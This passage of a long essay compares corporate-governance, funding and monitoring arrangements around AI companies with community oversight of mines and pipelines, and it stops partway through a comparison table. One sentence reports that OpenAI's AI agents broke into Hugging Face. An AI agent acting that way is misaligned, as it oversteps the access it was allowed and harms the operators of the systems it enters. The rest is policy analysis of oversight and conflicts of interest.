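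The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charitable assets and could have gone to court to block the restructuring plan. Delay would also have been costly, as it is for a mine. SoftBank, which had recently agreed to invest $30 billion, could take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. This gave the attorneys general considerable leverage over a company that otherwise needed nobody's permission.

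Several groups asked them to use it. Public Citizen, a campaign group, wrote in September 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of Californian charities, unions and community groups, wanted to keep the charity's assets for the public and put them under independent control. It grew to more than 60 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Another group, Not for Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates, sent a detailed legal letter in April 2025. The letter listed six safeguards that the plan would weaken or remove, including the rule that OpenAI's mission came before profit.

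In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Not for Private Gain found that the new plan would remove the limit on profits and leave the other five safeguards at risk. SoftBank's finance chief said nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view.

The attorneys general negotiated further terms and let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Different petitioners had wanted different things, but their main requests can be compared with the result:

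| What petitioners asked for | What the October 2025 terms gave them |
|---|---|
| The charity keeps control | Yes, formally. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit | Partly. Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but must balance it with profit on other matters |
| Attorneys general can keep enforcing the mission | Partly. They attached conditions and get advance notice of major changes in governance |
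| The charity has an independent board | Mostly no. At least two of its directors must not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange this |
| Investors' profits stay limited | No |
| The charity's assets go to an independent foundation | No. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company |

The petitioners can reasonably claim some credit for the May reversal. OpenAI had published its original plan, so readers can see what changed, and the company named civic leaders among its reasons for the change. But Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring, and Meta had written to California's attorney general to oppose it. The attorneys general might also have objected to the first plan without any petition, since protecting charitable assets is part of their job.

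Relying on the officials' power also limited the petitioners, who could supply arguments and public attention but had no seat in the negotiations and could not reject the terms. The officials had to consider what they could win in court and, presumably, the effect on a large employer, and they settled for less than the petitioners wanted. By agreeing, the officials lost much of their leverage, as Aboriginal landowners do when they agree to exploration, although the officials can still enforce the conditions.

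### The commission that OpenAI convened

While the attorneys general were considering the plan, OpenAI set up its own commission to advise on the charity's future work. Its members included Dolores Huerta, a labour organiser, and Robert Ross, the former head of the California Endowment, a foundation created when a nonprofit health insurer became a business in the 1990s. Ross knew from experience how to separate a charity's money from a company. The commission held forums across California and published a report.

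The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI created a $50 million community fund, as the commission had recommended. The commission also wanted more openness, closer contact with affected communities and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial needs. A few months later, the charity and the company still shared all but one of their directors. By then the commission had disbanded. Its advice was not binding, and it had no role in checking whether OpenAI followed that advice.

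The fund was real money and the forums may have been useful. But critics would expect a company to accept this sort of advice, because it cost OpenAI little and did not change who controlled it. The attorneys general got a formal guarantee of the charity's control and a separate safety committee. OpenAI heard many of the same concerns from its advisers and the attorneys general. The main difference was that it could not safely finish the restructuring if the attorneys general objected.

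### Boards and trusts inside the companies

The OpenAI Foundation now has the closest thing to a veto over a frontier model. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though, which makes it awkward for them to overrule the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the two bodies as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The Foundation's wealth, about $130 billion on paper, consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so directors who halt an important model would reduce the value of their own charity. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, sees the shareholding as a strength, since the charity will have more to give away if the company does well.

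In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity used its strongest formal power and fired Sam Altman. About 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold special shares that let them elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and they choose their own successors. In principle, they could install directors who would delay a model at investors' expense. But when Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is not publicly known to have overruled management, which might mean that the two agree or that the trustees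 prefer to avoid conflict.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares these structures with that of Google, an ordinary for-profit company. Lévesque argues that all three companies need huge amounts of money to train and run their models, and that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their founding documents promise.

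The argument about money is persuasive, but "any" is a strong claim. OpenAI gave up its erotic mode, for example, although some of its investors had also objected to it. A clean test is hard to find because a company can nearly always say it needs the revenue to pursue its mission. Cohen and Suzor also point out that companies and governments agree on serving the public interest partly because they have never agreed on what it requires. A judge would have little basis for deciding whether a company has failed to "benefit humanity".

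Outsiders would also struggle to get the question to court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its purpose. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, a foundation or union pension fund could afford enough shares to sue. Winning would still be hard, because directors have wide discretion over how they strike the balance. As of May 2025, legal scholars could not find a case in which anyone had enforced such a purpose.

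### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders binding power over one kind of decision. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, whose members include academics, journalists and former politicians, has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. If the board rules that Meta should restore or remove a post, Meta has to do so unless that would break the law. Meta must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

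The limits of the Oversight Board's power became clear in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta did not need the board's approval, and the changes affected far more posts than the board could review on appeal. The board later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily. The board also has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

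Even so, the board shows that a technology company can accept outside rulings and still function. A developer could give a similar body the final say on, for example, appeals by users whose accounts it has closed. This would help those users, and each ruling would burden the company very little, which is probably why this kind of power is the easiest to obtain.

### Why a model is harder to refuse than a site

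The comparison with mining works fairly well for data centres but badly for the models that run in them. In the United States a company generally does not need a permit to train or release a model, so there is no equivalent of the zoning vote in Saline. A model can also harm people who have never used it, and no township board or land council could speak for everyone it affects around the world.

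Rivals are another difficulty. If a community refuses a mine, the gold stays in the ground, but if somebody could make OpenAI hold back a model, another company might release a similar one a few months later. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to prepare for the risks. But OpenAI would bear the whole cost of waiting and lose some customers to its rivals. IHRB attributes the backlash against data centres and the unease about frontier models to the same failure of governance, but it proposes different remedies. For communities near data centres it suggests benefit agreements, and for frontier models it wants shared safety standards, independent audits and disclosure of risks before release.

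A council with power over a site cannot easily control what is trained there either. Saline's settlement limits the data centre's noise but not what OpenAI may train there. A bolder council might ask for such a limit, but the law makes that difficult. Anti-bribery rules make it hard for local governments to trade approval for unrelated benefits, Spotlight PA (2026) reports, and binding agreements are supposed to deal with harms that the project itself may cause. A council can much more easily ask for a new fire engine than for safety limits on a model. Blocking enough sites would eventually slow the training of useful models as well as dangerous ones.

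People outside a developer can still pressure it to change its decisions. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos argues that governments have leverage because they control access to their markets, and that organised public pressure has repeatedly changed what companies do. In March 2023, for example, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month, though it was already under pressure to protect young users. In both cases OpenAI changed the safeguards on a product already on the market rather than giving up the model.

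Customers have the simplest remedy, because they can switch to another developer. Competition makes this easy, and also makes it costly for one company to hold back a model. Switching helps most with faults that users notice and care about. Customers have much less reason to leave over a risk that falls on other people.

Staff have more leverage than customers because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers, and staff can object before a product exists. Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages to describe a recent case in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. But employees may also use this power against a safeguard, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Their victories can also be temporary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out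 AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise without needing the agreement of the employees who had won it.

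## Who pays the groups that are consulted

Outside groups have to find money for both expertise and time. The Google employees who protested in 2018 did not, because they already understood the technology and drew a salary while they organised. A village that receives a long environmental study needs a water specialist to read it, and a charity that wants to question a model's safety tests needs someone who can run such tests. The company is often the only party that can afford to pay for this help, and it has a reason to pay quickly because it is waiting for an answer.

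If a group refuses the company's money, it may have to rely on volunteers, as Oakland's privacy commission did. If it accepts, it may hesitate to say things the company dislikes. But company money comes in very different forms, and five features decide how much independence a group keeps:

- Who sets the amount. A company can agree to a study and then pay too little for anyone to do it properly.
- Who picks the recipient. A company that chooses friendly groups never has to ask them for anything.
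- Whether the payer can withdraw the money. Declining to renew a grant has much the same effect as cancelling it, and attracts less attention.
- Whether conditions attach. A contract may restrict what the group publishes, or the payer may fund only certain subjects.
- Whether the recipient discloses the money. Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure, but it lets other people allow for it.

### How mining paid for advice

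In most countries, a company that wants to open a mine hires the consultants who study its environmental effects. This is partly reasonable, since taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for studies of a private project, but the consultants also want the company to hire them again. Opponents of the mine at Tambogrande in Peru got a second opinion in 2001, when Oxfam America and two North American groups that monitor mining paid Robert Moran, an American water specialist, to review the project. He found serious gaps in the company's early environmental data. His review gave the farmers a technical case against the mine a year before they voted, though they depended on limes and mangoes for their living and might well have voted the same way without it.

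The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the rechecks.

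Canada pays some participants with public money. In 1974 the federal government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. Berger persuaded the government to give about C$1.8 million to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others who could not otherwise have presented their own evidence. In 1977 he recommended delaying the pipeline for ten years so that Indigenous land claims could be settled first, and ruling out any pipeline across the northern Yukon. The companies never built the Mackenzie Valley pipeline. Berger also held hearings in dozens of northern communities, so the funded groups were not the only people who persuaded him.

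The federal agency that assesses large projects now has a permanent fund to support participants. A committee reviews the applications, and the agency publishes the awards. A company cannot punish a critic by stopping this money. But the grants often cover only part of what a group spends. They also pay for taking part in the government's review, so the government chooses the questions.

The Squamish Nation in British Columbia went further and ran its own assessment. Woodfibre LNG wanted to build a plant on the site of an old pulp mill to liquefy natural gas for export. The companies behind the plant and its pipeline agreed to pay for the assessment, but the Nation hired its own consultants and made its own decision. In 2015 it set 25 conditions for the companies and the province. One gave the Nation a say over how the plant would be cooled. Woodfibre had planned to use seawater, which worried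 people watching herring return to Howe Sound. The Nation chose air cooling, and the company changed its design.

This change to an expensive piece of equipment can be traced to a study that the company paid for. But the Nation also had leverage, because Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples. The Nation could have gone to court if governments had approved the plant over its objections. A group with the same budget but no legal rights might have received a reply without getting the change.

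In 2018 the Nation's council voted eight to six to approve the benefits agreements that followed, which included business contracts and about C$226 million in cash over 40 years. Unlike the assessment money, this cash gave the Nation a financial interest in the plant. The close vote suggests that many members still had doubts.

A pooled fund puts an intermediary between the payer and the group. The Northern Territory's land councils draw on one of the largest, an Aboriginal fund that receives the equivalent of mining royalties. It covers their budgets, including lawyers and mining specialists, and no single company can cut off the money. The government does have some power over it, because a minister has approved the councils' budgets since a 2006 amendment. Before that, they received a fixed 40% of the royalty payments.

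A much smaller fund in British Columbia pays lawyers for community groups and First Nations in environmental disputes. The charity West Coast Environmental Law runs it with money from the province's Law Foundation, whose income comes from interest on lawyers' trust accounts. Mining companies have no control over the fund, but the grants are too small to pay for years of litigation.

| | Company's own consultants | Canadian participant fund | Squamish assessment | Northern Territory land councils |
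|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount | Company | Federal agency | Nation and companies negotiate | Federal government |
| Who picks the recipient | Company | Federal agency, advised by a committee | Nation hires its own consultants | Fixed by law |
| Who could withdraw it | Company | Federal agency | Companies, within the limits of a contract | Federal government |
| What it pays for | A study that the company commissions | Taking part in the official review | The Nation's own review | The councils' legal duties, including negotiation |
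| What is public | Usually the study, seldom the fee | The awards | The Nation's conditions | The councils' annual accounts |

### OpenAI's grants to charities

The OpenAI Foundation runs the People-First AI Fund, the community fund that OpenAI's own commission recommended. The fund began with a $50 million round in 2025. In October 2026, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second $50 million round for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each.

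OpenAI's grants are unrestricted, so a charity can spend its grant on rent or salaries, and it can use any company's AI products or none. JustFix, a group in New York, is exploring tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. The grants give OpenAI little direct control over such groups.

The company has more control over who gets the money. The Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the company, sets the size of the fund and its priorities, which in 2026 were community services, the arts and local journalism. None of these is scrutiny of AI companies, so a watchdog would have to qualify as something else, such as a local newsroom. The announcement describes the recipients as exploring how AI can help communities. That is a fair subject for a grant, but a group that wants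 to know whether its community should refuse a data centre is unlikely to think it fits that description.

Most recipients in the second round were new to the fund, so a charity cannot count on a second grant. OpenAI could therefore stop funding a critic without cancelling a grant. This doesn't mean it has done so, and spreading money among more groups is a good reason to choose new ones. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a group was passed over for that reason or for its criticism.

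A charity considering a grant from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund should ask the same questions, especially whether anyone outside Anthropic chooses the recipients and whether a group that criticises the company can win a second grant.

### OpenAI's money in newsrooms

Journalists who cover AI have a conflict of interest when an AI company pays for part of their newsroom. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. By his account, OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave, and has made other large gifts. The money came through the People-First AI Fund and two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.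 Both intermediaries have been Tofel's consulting clients.

Tofel warns newsrooms to be clear-eyed about such a large donor, but he doesn't want them to refuse the money. He thinks vetting donors causes its own problem. If a newsroom bans some donors, readers may doubt that it can cover those donors fairly and may assume it approves of the rest. He also doesn't object to how newsrooms are using OpenAI's money.

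The intermediaries can choose who gets a grant, which puts some distance between OpenAI and the newsrooms, but this helps less when one company supplies all the money. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million to Lenfest's programme, which places AI specialists in newsrooms. Microsoft helped pay for the programme when it began in 2024, but Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI is funding the new round alone. If OpenAI stopped, Lenfest would have to find another backer or shrink the programme. Half of the money is in product credits, which also give newsrooms a reason to build their tools on OpenAI's models. The People-First grants don't create that incentive.

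Groups worried about AI fund journalism too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Reporters may feel pressure to make AI sound more dangerous if they have a grant from this nonprofit, or less dangerous if they have one from OpenAI. The same five features apply, including disclosure to readers.

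### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's campaign on child safety in California is a much worse case, because some of the groups that endorsed it did not know who was paying for it. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both texts, the measure with more votes would win.

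On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the new measure, which required age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and banned advertising aimed at children. But the group gave up its original provision letting people sue companies that broke the rules, and the merged measure left enforcement to the state's attorney general (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026).

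OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. Common Sense Media no longer had to fight a rich opponent, and OpenAI gained a partner whom parents trust. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane says that building trust is important for "the societal license to be able to operate", which is close to the mining industry's term, "social license to operate".

Other child safety groups were less pleased. They had been working with Common Sense Media on legislation, but it negotiated with OpenAI without them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two of these groups objected in a letter that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could leave out emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett, who leads one of the groups, also worried that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure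 once voters passed it.

The campaign's committee was called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed that January with California's campaign finance regulator, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name, but few people check a state filing before answering an email. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, drawing on an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, reports that the coalition did not mention OpenAI in its messages to child safety groups or on its website, although the company was paying for all of it.

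*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) gives more of the Standard's findings. The emails in February called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March, when the coalition was asking groups to endorse general principles, that mention was gone. Two of the 14 organisations listed as members resigned after they learned about OpenAI's funding, and a third organisation first heard about it from the Standard's reporter. One nonprofit leader told the reporter it was "a very grimy feeling". Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined.

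The principles were vague and fairly uncontroversial, and some of the groups might have endorsed them even if they had known OpenAI was asking. OpenAI could therefore have asked openly, which makes the concealment harder to defend. The concealment also undermined the endorsements OpenAI was paying to obtain. Legislators take a charity's endorsement seriously because they assume the charity made up its own mind, and a charity cannot fully do that without knowing who is asking.

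The ballot measure never reached voters. Common Sense Media met its critics in February, and the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March a wider group of organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which signed their letter, quoted the line "A company with this record does not get to write the rules" and said the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

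OpenAI and others helped write the rules. On August 31 the company endorsed a California senate bill, SB 1119. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presents the bill as building partly on OpenAI's work on the ballot measure. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, among other child safety laws described in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Austin, 2026). The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI in August 2025.

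Adam's Law keeps much of the January deal, including age checks, parental controls and audits. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, such as emotional manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. The critics had complained in their letter about the lack of protection against that kind of harm. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reports tense negotiations that also involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. O'Leary was pleased that the law left room for ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

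The critics probably deserve some credit for the stronger result. They told legislators what the deal lacked while Common Sense Media was defending it, and they did not depend on OpenAI's $10 million. But two legislators who wrote the bill had said in January that the legislature should act whatever happened to the ballot measure, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had made it hard to leave liability out of the bill. OpenAI's money may also have helped by keeping pressure on the legislature to act. Common Sense Media can fairly argue that its deal moved OpenAI from opposing the 2025 bill to supporting a fairly strict law.

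### METR and the price of refusing

Outside evaluators have a stronger reason than most charities to refuse company money, because people rely on them to judge the companies. METR is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

The rule on employees seems to have been looser in the past. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an appeal for donations that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That is a high limit, since an organisation with a budget of $10 million could have taken nearly $5 million from people whose savings depended on the companies it was testing. Even if no donor complained, its managers would have known that an unwelcome report might reduce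 those donations.

METR refuses this money but still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. With so many donors, no single one should be able to close METR down by withdrawing, though that depends on how much each gives. METR's *Why donate?* says that gifts through its recommended website arrive in unrestricted batches, so small donors cannot attach conditions.

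METR lists its main supporters without giving amounts. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more. These include $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Readers can see how much Epoch AI depends on one donor, which they could not learn from a list of names.

METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, for general research as well as for evaluations, and Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, has much the same policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

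An evaluator could use donors' money to replace free use of a company's models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or the company's internal records from anyone else. A company that disliked a METR report could therefore share less next time without affecting METR's funding.

### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

An evaluator can refuse money from AI companies and still depend on their success. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the fund has recommended grants to METR. METR's ban covers employees of the developers, and neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn is an employee.

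The link between AI companies' wealth and the groups that scrutinize them is likely to grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

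This dependence is weaker than dependence on a company grant. OpenAI did not choose Redwood's donor, set the size of the grant or gain any power to end it. An investor who funds safety research may also want it to find problems, since a disaster would harm the investment as well as everyone else. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed.

A donor with most of their wealth in one company may be reluctant to pay for a campaign to stop that company from releasing models. They might not refuse outright but find other projects more promising. Evaluators would also lose funding at the same time in a crash. If half of a foundation's wealth is in AI shares and those shares fall by half, the foundation loses a quarter of its wealth. AI companies under the same financial pressure might cut their own safety spending just as evaluators were laying people off.

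An evaluator that wants to avoid all this has few large donors left. Much of the $40 billion would presumably come from developers' employees, whose donations METR's rule would exclude while they work there. Governments could pay, as Canada's does for project reviews, though they too may want a domestic AI industry to succeed. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has raised the idea of pooled funding from the industry. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this could work if companies could not choose their own auditors. If they could, auditors would still compete to please them, even though the companies no longer paid them directly.

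### When company money is harmless

Some people who have taken AI companies' money report no pressure. Ben Werdmuller was ProPublica's senior director of technology when it hired two AI specialists through Lenfest's programme. He describes himself as far from an AI enthusiast and writes that he never felt he had to be less careful because of the funding (Werdmuller 2026, *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*). His account is believable, and he has left ProPublica, so he no longer has a grant to protect. But ProPublica is a well-known newsroom with many donors, so it could have lost the grant without much trouble. A local paper with three reporters might feel more pressure.

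The Squamish assessment is better evidence because it shows what the group did as well as how it felt. The companies paid for a study and then had to redesign the plant because of it. They could not choose the consultants, and they still needed the Nation's cooperation after paying. The source of the money seems to matter much less when a group can pick its own experts and has something the company needs.

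There is also a practical argument for taking company money. Most community groups will never raise $71 million from foundations. If they refuse all company money, the people with the most at stake may be absent, leaving lobbyists and well-funded charities to speak for them. A legal aid office in Bakersfield that accepts an OpenAI grant can probably help more tenants, and it was unlikely to investigate OpenAI anyway.

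Recipients are poorly placed to notice a grant's effect on them. An editor may choose a different story, or a charity may decide that another campaign is more urgent, without anyone thinking about the donor. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted on proposed US federal regulations. After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than those of other nonprofits. Regulators' explanations of their final rules were also closer to the company's comments when its recent grantees had commented too.

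Companies may have given money to groups that already agreed with them, so the study does not prove that grants changed anybody's mind. But a company can still benefit if it pays the groups that agree with it and its critics cannot afford to take part, because officials will then hear more agreement than there is. This can happen even when every recipient is free to speak, so it matters who picks the recipients and whether anyone pays the critics.

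## Who checks the company's conduct

A group with its own money and experts still needs to know what a company is doing, and the company holds most of that information. An independent monitor can supply it, though few monitors are completely independent of the company they watch. Mining and oil companies have worked with several kinds of monitor since the 1990s, some far more effective than others.

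### The watchdog at the Ekati diamond mine

Ekati, Canada's first diamond mine, opened in 1998 on the tundra about 300 kilometres north-east of Yellowknife. Indigenous peoples fish in the lakes around it and have long hunted the Bathurst caribou herd, which migrates through the area. The federal government would not give the mine final approval until its owner, BHP, had made progress on an environmental agreement. BHP signed the agreement with the federal and territorial governments in January 1997. It created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, a nonprofit that monitors both the mine and its regulators.

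Indigenous organisations appoint four of the Agency's seven directors, and the company and the two governments jointly choose the other three. The company has to pay for the Agency, which costs several hundred thousand Canadian dollars a year, and would break the agreement if it stopped paying because it disliked a report. The Agency still exists after several changes in the mine's ownership.

The company must also share its environmental data. The Agency keeps a public library of the material and publishes its recommendations every year. The company and the governments can reject a recommendation, but they must give reasons, and the Agency publishes their replies. The Agency also sends technical comments to the regional water board, which can put binding limits in the mine's licence. It can therefore get results even when it fails to persuade the company.

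Its influence is real but hard to separate from that of others. For years it pressed the company to control emissions from its waste incinerators, and the company eventually installed new incinerators. But federal scientists, who had found dioxins in the sediment of a nearby lake, also wanted the emissions controlled.

The Bathurst caribou herd fell from about 470,000 animals in 1986 to about 6,000 in 2021. Hunting, natural cycles, a changing climate and several mines may all have contributed, and a monitor with rights at only one of those mines cannot work out their combined effect.

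### Experts who work for the neighbours

In Montana, residents monitor two platinum and palladium mines north of Yellowstone National Park, with help from experts whom the mining company pays. Three local groups, whose members include many ranchers, had been fighting the mines' expansion before they signed the Good Neighbor Agreement with the Stillwater Mining Company in May 2000. The agreement is a contract, so it does not depend on the current managers' goodwill, and it has bound the foreign companies that later bought the business.

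The residents choose their own technical consultants, and the company pays the consultants' fees up to an agreed amount. Representatives of both sides meet regularly to go through the data and plans. A rancher can ask a water engineer whether the company's explanation makes sense, and the engineer does not need to please the company to be hired again.

One result concerned nitrogen, which explosives leave in mine water and which can feed algae in rivers. The company worked with the residents' consultants on treating the water with bacteria. Its discharges fell well below what the state's permit allowed, so the permit cannot explain the reduction. The company may have wanted cleaner water for its own reasons, but the residents had the expertise to propose a particular treatment, and the contract gave them regular chances to press for it.

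The agreement covers two mines in a thinly populated area, where the people most affected are fairly easy to identify. The groups could also credibly threaten to keep fighting the expansion. Residents with neither advantage may find it much harder to get a company to pay for experts it does not choose.

### Why free reporting failed in Chad

The pipeline from Chad's oil fields to the coast of Cameroon had some of the best-known monitors in the industry. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil built it for about $4 billion, with the help of World Bank loans approved in 2000. Chad passed a law that reserved most of its oil income for priorities such as health and education. The Bank's president appointed an International Advisory Group, led by Mamadou Lamine Loum, a former prime minister of Senegal, to visit both countries and publish its findings.

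The group reported freely and warned early on that the companies were building the pipeline much faster than Chad was learning to manage the money. The warning was correct, but the group could not make anyone slow down construction, and oil began to flow in 2003.

In late 2005 Chad's parliament voted to loosen the law, including by letting the government spend more of the money on security. The Bank suspended its lending to Chad, and the two reached a compromise in 2006. But Chad was now earning well over a billion dollars a year from the oil and owed the Bank only about $66 million for the project. In September 2008 Chad repaid the loans early and the Bank withdrew, which left the advisers without the one institution that could penalise Chad for ignoring them.

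The World Bank's leverage was greatest before the pipeline was built, when Chad and the companies both wanted its approval. That leverage shrank with every month of oil sales. A monitor that can publish freely may still have little effect if the body behind it has already given the company or government what they need.

### BP's panel at Tangguh

BP created its own advisory panel in 2002 for Tangguh, a gas project in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. George Mitchell, the former US senator who had led peace talks in Northern Ireland, chaired the panel, and its members included a Papuan church leader. The panel visited the area, met villagers and critics, and published its reports. BP replied to them publicly.

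The main worry was security, because Indonesian soldiers had a long record of abuses in the region and a gas plant might have brought more soldiers. BP's advisory panel supported the company's plan to rely mostly on local guards, and BP kept to it. This was valuable, but BP already had strong reasons to keep soldiers away, including the risk of lawsuits. The panel probably made it harder for BP to drop the plan later. BP chose the panel's members, paid for their work and decided what they would advise on, so villagers could not rely on them to ask whether the plant should exist.

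### Community committees in Latin America

Ekati and Stillwater are successes, but both are in a rich region with working courts. The UN Development Programme's *Participatory Environmental Monitoring Committees in Mining Contexts* (2019) compares nine committees in four Latin American countries, where residents usually have less money and less legal recourse. Members typically collect water samples with technicians from a company or agency, or watch the technicians do it, and then explain the results to their neighbours.

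People can be more willing to believe the results if they take part in the sampling. But many committees depend on the company or the state for money, training and laboratory work, which gives sceptical neighbours a reason not to trust them. The committees also rarely have the power to order anything. A committee that finds polluted water has to take its results to a regulator, and if the regulator does nothing, the committee may lose support because it found a problem it could not solve. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but the advisers in Chad had much the same difficulty. They were right about the money and could not get anyone to act in time.

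### Five conditions

Five conditions explain most of the difference between these monitors. A monitor needs access that the company cannot refuse, control over its own questions, freedom to publish, funding that nobody can withdraw because of its findings, and someone obliged to act on those findings.

| Condition | Ekati | Stillwater | Chad–Cameroon | Tangguh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by right | Yes, under the agreement | Yes, under the contract | Only while the World Bank was involved | No, BP allowed it |
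| Control of the questions | The Agency, on environmental matters | Residents, on matters in the contract | The advisers, within terms set by the Bank | The panel, within terms set by BP |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | Yes, apart from confidential business information | Yes | Yes |
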